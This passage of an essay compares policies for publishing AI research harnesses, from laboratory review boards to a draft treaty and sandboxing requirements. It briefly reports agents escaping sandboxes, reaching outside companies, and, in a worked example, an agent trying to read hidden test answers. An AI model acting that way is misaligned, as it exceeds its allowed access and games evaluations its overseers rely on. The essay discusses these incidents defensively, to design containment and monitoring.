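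A conference panel also sees a paper late, often after the code is public. The recommendation for early review addresses this only if research leaders follow it voluntarily. Biology has a national body for such cases, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, and the Partnership on AI would like the AI field to consider something similar. But the board's record is ambiguous, because it once recommended redacting some research and then reversed itself after the scientists revised their manuscript, so it is unclear whether they would have complied.

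### Review boards inside laboratories

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) proposed that each leading laboratory set up its own board to consider catastrophic risks. The board would have at least one member from each of the laboratory's technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would read the abstract of every planned paper, skim the relevant parts and exempt most papers from review. They would read the remaining papers in full and recommend publication, partial publication or secrecy, perhaps within two weeks. Each laboratory could choose whether the recommendation was binding.

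Wasil and colleagues expected a board to fully review only three to ten major decisions at the publication rates of the time (OpenAI's website listed 18 papers for 2022). They also encouraged researchers to consult the board before writing a paper or starting a large training run, because plans are harder to change later.

Before a decision, the research team would fill in a questionnaire. Two of its questions are especially relevant to a harness:

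- Suppose the release led to a catastrophe, meaning 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses. What might have happened? If the team can think of a story that is "at least somewhat plausible", it should consider other ways to release the work.
- Suppose another group had released this work and the laboratory didn't already have it. Would it make the laboratory's own progress easier, or put pressure on it to move faster?

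The question about catastrophe leaves out how likely the story is. A team could probably think of a story for any capable agent, so the question would flag many harmless packages along with the dangerous ones. The question about rivals is better, because researchers usually know which of their competitors' results they would like to have. For a harness that improves AI training, an honest team would often have to answer yes.

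The questionnaire ends with a release plan, in which the team states what it will release, to whom, when, how and why, and how it will prevent leaks and watch for problems. The team could publish this plan even if it withheld the code, and outsiders would learn much more than laboratories usually disclose.

A board of employees may find it hard to oppose its own managers. If executives are excited about a release, a member who recommends against it might fear retaliation. Wasil and colleagues reply that leaders should support the board openly and explain any disagreement, and that an outside organisation could eventually run it. The outside board is the stronger reply, because an internal board would weigh the company's commercial interests as well as the risk of catastrophe, and outsiders still couldn't tell whether a recipe was kept private for profit or for safety.

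Authors can also treat a questionnaire as a formality and invent justifications for a decision they have already made. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that checklists reduce deaths in surgery, but note that checklists depend on a workplace that takes safety seriously. Surgical checklists also consist mostly of definite steps, such as confirming the patient's identity, whereas this questionnaire asks people to predict how strangers will use their work.

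### Releasing in stages or by permission

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest model to the largest, which delayed the full release by a few months. A harness doesn't come in a similar range of sizes, but researchers could release their work in parts. For example, they could start with the paper, the limits they placed on the agents and the failures they saw, then add the code for the best method, and publish the harness last.

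The authors decide when to move from one stage to the next, usually by looking for signs of misuse. Critics object that outsiders, now helped by coding agents, can rebuild the missing layers during the delay. The delay is therefore useful only if someone uses it for work that takes time, such as testing the harness or preparing a defence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation complained that OpenAI gave no date for a full release of GPT-2. Authors could address this complaint by announcing the date and the work they want to finish first.

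Under structured access, OpenAI's approach to GPT-3, developers don't give out copies. For a harness, approved outsiders could submit a research problem, and the authors would run the agents in their own sandbox and return the results and logs. The authors would judge each application by who the applicant is and what the experiment is for. This protects against accidents better than publishing the code, because nobody has to build a new sandbox.

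Having authors host the harness for outside groups would also be expensive. If a run costs $20,000, one run for each of ten groups would cost $200,000. The larger objection is that outsiders would need permission from the people whose work they want to check, and an error in the authors' scoring server would appear in every rerun. A neutral institute could remove the conflict of interest by hosting the harness and choosing its users, but reviewers would still need to read the code to find the scoring error.

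### Waiting for a fix, or for a rival

In computer security, researchers who find a flaw customarily tell the software's maker first, then decide when to publish based on whether a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. This practice works for a harness whose agents have discovered a flaw in somebody's software, or whose authors have found a hole in their own sandbox that they can close. It doesn't help if the worry is that the harness makes AI research cheaper, since no software maker can fix that. Supporters could reply that authors might notify the companies that supply the agents' models, which could then watch for misuse of the new harness. That would protect against misuse by users of commercial models, but not by people who run open-weight models themselves.

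Wasil and colleagues propose a different kind of delay, called responsive release. The researchers write their paper and put it in an encrypted private store with a timestamp and a statement of why they are withholding it. They publish both once another team publishes the same or a sufficiently similar finding. If nobody does so within a set time, they may publish anyway. The timestamp proves that they made the discovery first. Robert Hooke did something similar when he published his law of springs as an anagram.

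This rule closely follows counterfactual availability, because researchers release a finding once somebody else has made it available. The proposal lists three drawbacks: researchers would have to share credit with whoever published first, people could disagree about whether two findings are similar enough, and safety research would appear later. It would let researchers appeal if the benefits of publication outweigh the risks.

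The rule could also cause deadlock. If five laboratories make the same discovery and all follow the rule, each will wait for another to publish, and the finding will stay private at least until the first time limit expires. If a sixth laboratory ignores the rule, the least cautious team decides when everybody else publishes. Even then the rule does some good, because the other five can add warnings and reports of their own failures to instructions that are already public, which could prevent accidents in unattended runs.

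### Secrecy labels at Conjecture

Connor Leahy, who kept his copy of GPT-2 private in 2019, later headed Conjecture, an AI safety company. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers ideas that would speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Such ideas can arise even in safety research. Under the policy, Conjecture labels every internal project secret, private, or public. Only selected individuals may know about a secret project, and only selected groups may know about a private one. Staff may discuss a public project with anyone but should use discretion.

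Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* requires each secret or private project to have a document listing who knows about it. A coordinator, Leahy, has access to all of these lists. The policy describes the lists as a small security risk, since they would show a thief whom to target.

Keeping the lists short makes a large difference. Wasil and colleagues imagine that each person has an independent 99.5% chance of keeping a secret. If five people know it, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.995⁵, or 2.5%. If 100 people know it, the chance is 39%, and with 500 it is 92%. (Wasil and colleagues give 60% for 100 people, but that is the chance that nobody leaks.)

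Critics complain that the policy describes how to handle a dangerous idea but hardly explains how to recognise one, which leaves the decision to the coordinator and project leaders. One possible reply is that a detailed public test would point readers towards the ideas Conjecture considers dangerous. That may be true, but the lack of such a test makes the policy hard for others to copy or criticise. The policy also protects only the company's own discoveries. The harm to science is small if the company says nothing about a secret project, and much larger if it uses the results to support a public claim about safety.

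### A treaty that would ban some publications

In November 2025, the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement between governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of such an agreement and acknowledges that the political will to adopt it doesn't yet exist.

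*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition's technical body would classify research as controlled or prohibited if it would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This would cover ways to train general-purpose AI with far less computing power, for instance, but not ordinary applications such as drug discovery.

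Article VIII of the draft requires governments to monitor controlled research and prevent prohibited research. Its fourth paragraph also forbids them to share prohibited research, including by publishing, teaching or hosting it. National agencies would apply the ban to researchers and set the penalties. The draft bans publication outright only for prohibited work. For controlled work, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that high-risk organisations and researchers register their plans in advance and submit their results for approval before publishing. Automated classifiers could do much of the checking.

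Small experiments are hard to police. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no technique that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But he says most people obey the law, and guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this range speculative.

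A ban on publishing would be easier to enforce than a ban on research, because an experiment run quietly may leave no trace, while anyone who posts prohibited instructions under their own name makes the offence public. However, the authorities would find the instructions only after other people could have copied them, and punishing the author wouldn't delete the copies.

Scher acknowledges that governments could also use such powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. He favours less intrusive tools, such as protected channels for whistleblowers, and asks for strong safeguards on the others. American law on the subject is unsettled. Since 1946 the United States has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article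 about the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think AI could cause human extinction, and argue that even a 10% chance would be intolerable. Readers who put the chance far lower have little reason to accept a worldwide limit on publication, and even those who agree with Scher and colleagues may prefer to start with voluntary limits. The draft mentions a precedent, the Asilomar conference of 1975, after which biologists followed voluntary guidelines that prohibited certain genetic experiments.

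### Instructions for running an agent safely

Most of these proposals deal with who gets a package and when, and leave open how the recipient should run it. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who studies attacks on AI agents, has some short advice on that, which Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, quotes and endorses:

- Run unattended coding agents in a container, a virtual machine or another sandbox.
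- Restrict their access to the network.
- Monitor them.
- Don't let them reach home directories, login keys or cloud credentials.

Rehberger's measures are aimed at attackers who try to take over an agent, but they also limit the damage when an agent goes wrong by itself. They address most of the weaknesses in autoresearch.

Conferences and code archives could make these measures a required part of replication instructions. The package itself should start in a container with the network closed, except for the few addresses the experiment needs, and removing these limits should require a deliberate step. Written advice alone wouldn't be enough, since users skip it and agents sometimes ignore it.

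Reviewers could test this without paying for the whole experiment. They could run the package with a short script in place of the agent. The script would try to contact an outside address and read a dummy password file. Both attempts should fail, and the monitor should report them and stop the run. The test might take an hour and would catch the kind of open connection that let Claude reach real companies in Anthropic's tests.

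Some experiments can't follow this advice exactly. An agent that runs on a commercial model must contact the model's supplier, and a harness that rents chips needs an account to pay for them. Authors can keep the credentials in a separate program outside the sandbox that accepts only certain requests and enforces a spending limit. They should install all software in advance, because OpenAI's agents got out through a service for installing software. Anthropic's offline sycophancy search suggests that removing internet access may reduce performance only slightly.

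The four measures also leave out some information that a person repeating an experiment needs. Authors should report what failures they saw and which model they tested, since another model may behave differently. The package should stop after a fixed time and let an agent report that a task is impossible, since unsolved tasks contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

One objection is that a sandbox can create false confidence, since OpenAI's speedrun agent got out of one. That is a good reason to require a monitor as well, and to say that the sandbox reduces risk but doesn't remove it. Another objection is that malicious users will delete the limits. This is true, but the requirement is meant to prevent accidents, and most people who download a package have no reason to make it more dangerous.

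Enforcement is harder. A conference could reject a paper whose package fails the test, but it could not screen packages released directly to the public, such as Karpathy's autoresearch. Websites that host code could display a badge on packages that pass, which would at least help users choose.

### One package under each rule

Suppose an AI company has built a harness in which agents look for ways to train language models with less computing power. A run takes five days and costs $20,000. Of that, $5,760 pays for 16 H100 chips at $3 per chip-hour, and the other $14,240 is spent running the agents' own model. The agents' best method reaches a given score with a fifth less computing power. During the run, one agent tried to read the hidden test answers, and the sandbox stopped it. The company wants to present the work at a conference.

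The table shows what the company would probably publish under each rule. These are judgements, because most of the rules leave room for interpretation.

| Rule | Who decides, and when | What the authors would publish |
|---|---|---|
| Conference panel | Outside experts, after peer review | Paper, costs, likely consequences and code for the best method; the harness goes only to vetted researchers |
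| Laboratory board and questionnaire | Company leaders, advised by safety staff before submission | Paper and best method, without the harness |
| Staged release | Authors, at each stage | Paper, limits and failures now; code for the method after three months; harness after six |
| Structured access | Authors, for each applicant | Paper and best method; approved outsiders can have the company run the harness |
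| Disclosure after a fix | Authors, once a fix is ready or a deadline passes | Everything at once, since the agents found no flaw in anyone's software |
| Responsive release | Authors, when a rival publishes or time runs out | Nothing at first; later everything, with a statement of why they waited |
| Secrecy labels | Project leaders and a coordinator, from the start | Nothing if the project is secret or private |
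| Draft treaty | International body and national agency, before the research and again before publication | Nothing if the research counts as prohibited; otherwise whatever the reviewers approve |
| Safe-running requirement | Authors, with a reviewer's test before acceptance | Everything, with a locked container, a monitor, limits on time and spending, and a list of failures |

The rules differ most on the harness. Under some of them, the company would publish the best method but keep the harness private. Readers would still learn from the paper that a five-day search works, and some would build their own harnesses. They wouldn't have the company's sandbox and might not know that an agent had tried to read the test answers. Under any rule that allows a paper, the company can reduce that danger by fully describing the harness's limits and failures, even if it withholds the code.

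The requirement for safe running does not reduce acceleration and could increase it, because a package that starts reliably in a container is easier to use. The company could combine this requirement with one of the other rules, for example by giving vetted researchers the locked version.

The treaty's limits on chips would hardly affect this package. The draft allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and training runs below 10^22 operations need no approval. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach that threshold, so in five days the company would reach about 7 × 10^21 operations even if it used all its computing power on a single model. Only the restrictions on research would apply. A saving of one fifth is probably too small to count as a dramatic reduction, but a harness that kept finding such savings might qualify. If the company had instead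 spent the whole $20,000 on chips, it would have used about 56 at once and needed a monitored facility.

If the agents searched for flaws in widely used software instead, the company would have software makers to notify, and could publish the flaws after the makers had repaired them. A conference panel would have a much stronger reason to withhold the harness. The treaty might not restrict the harness at all, since the draft doesn't cover research that serves specific applications without making AI more capable in general.
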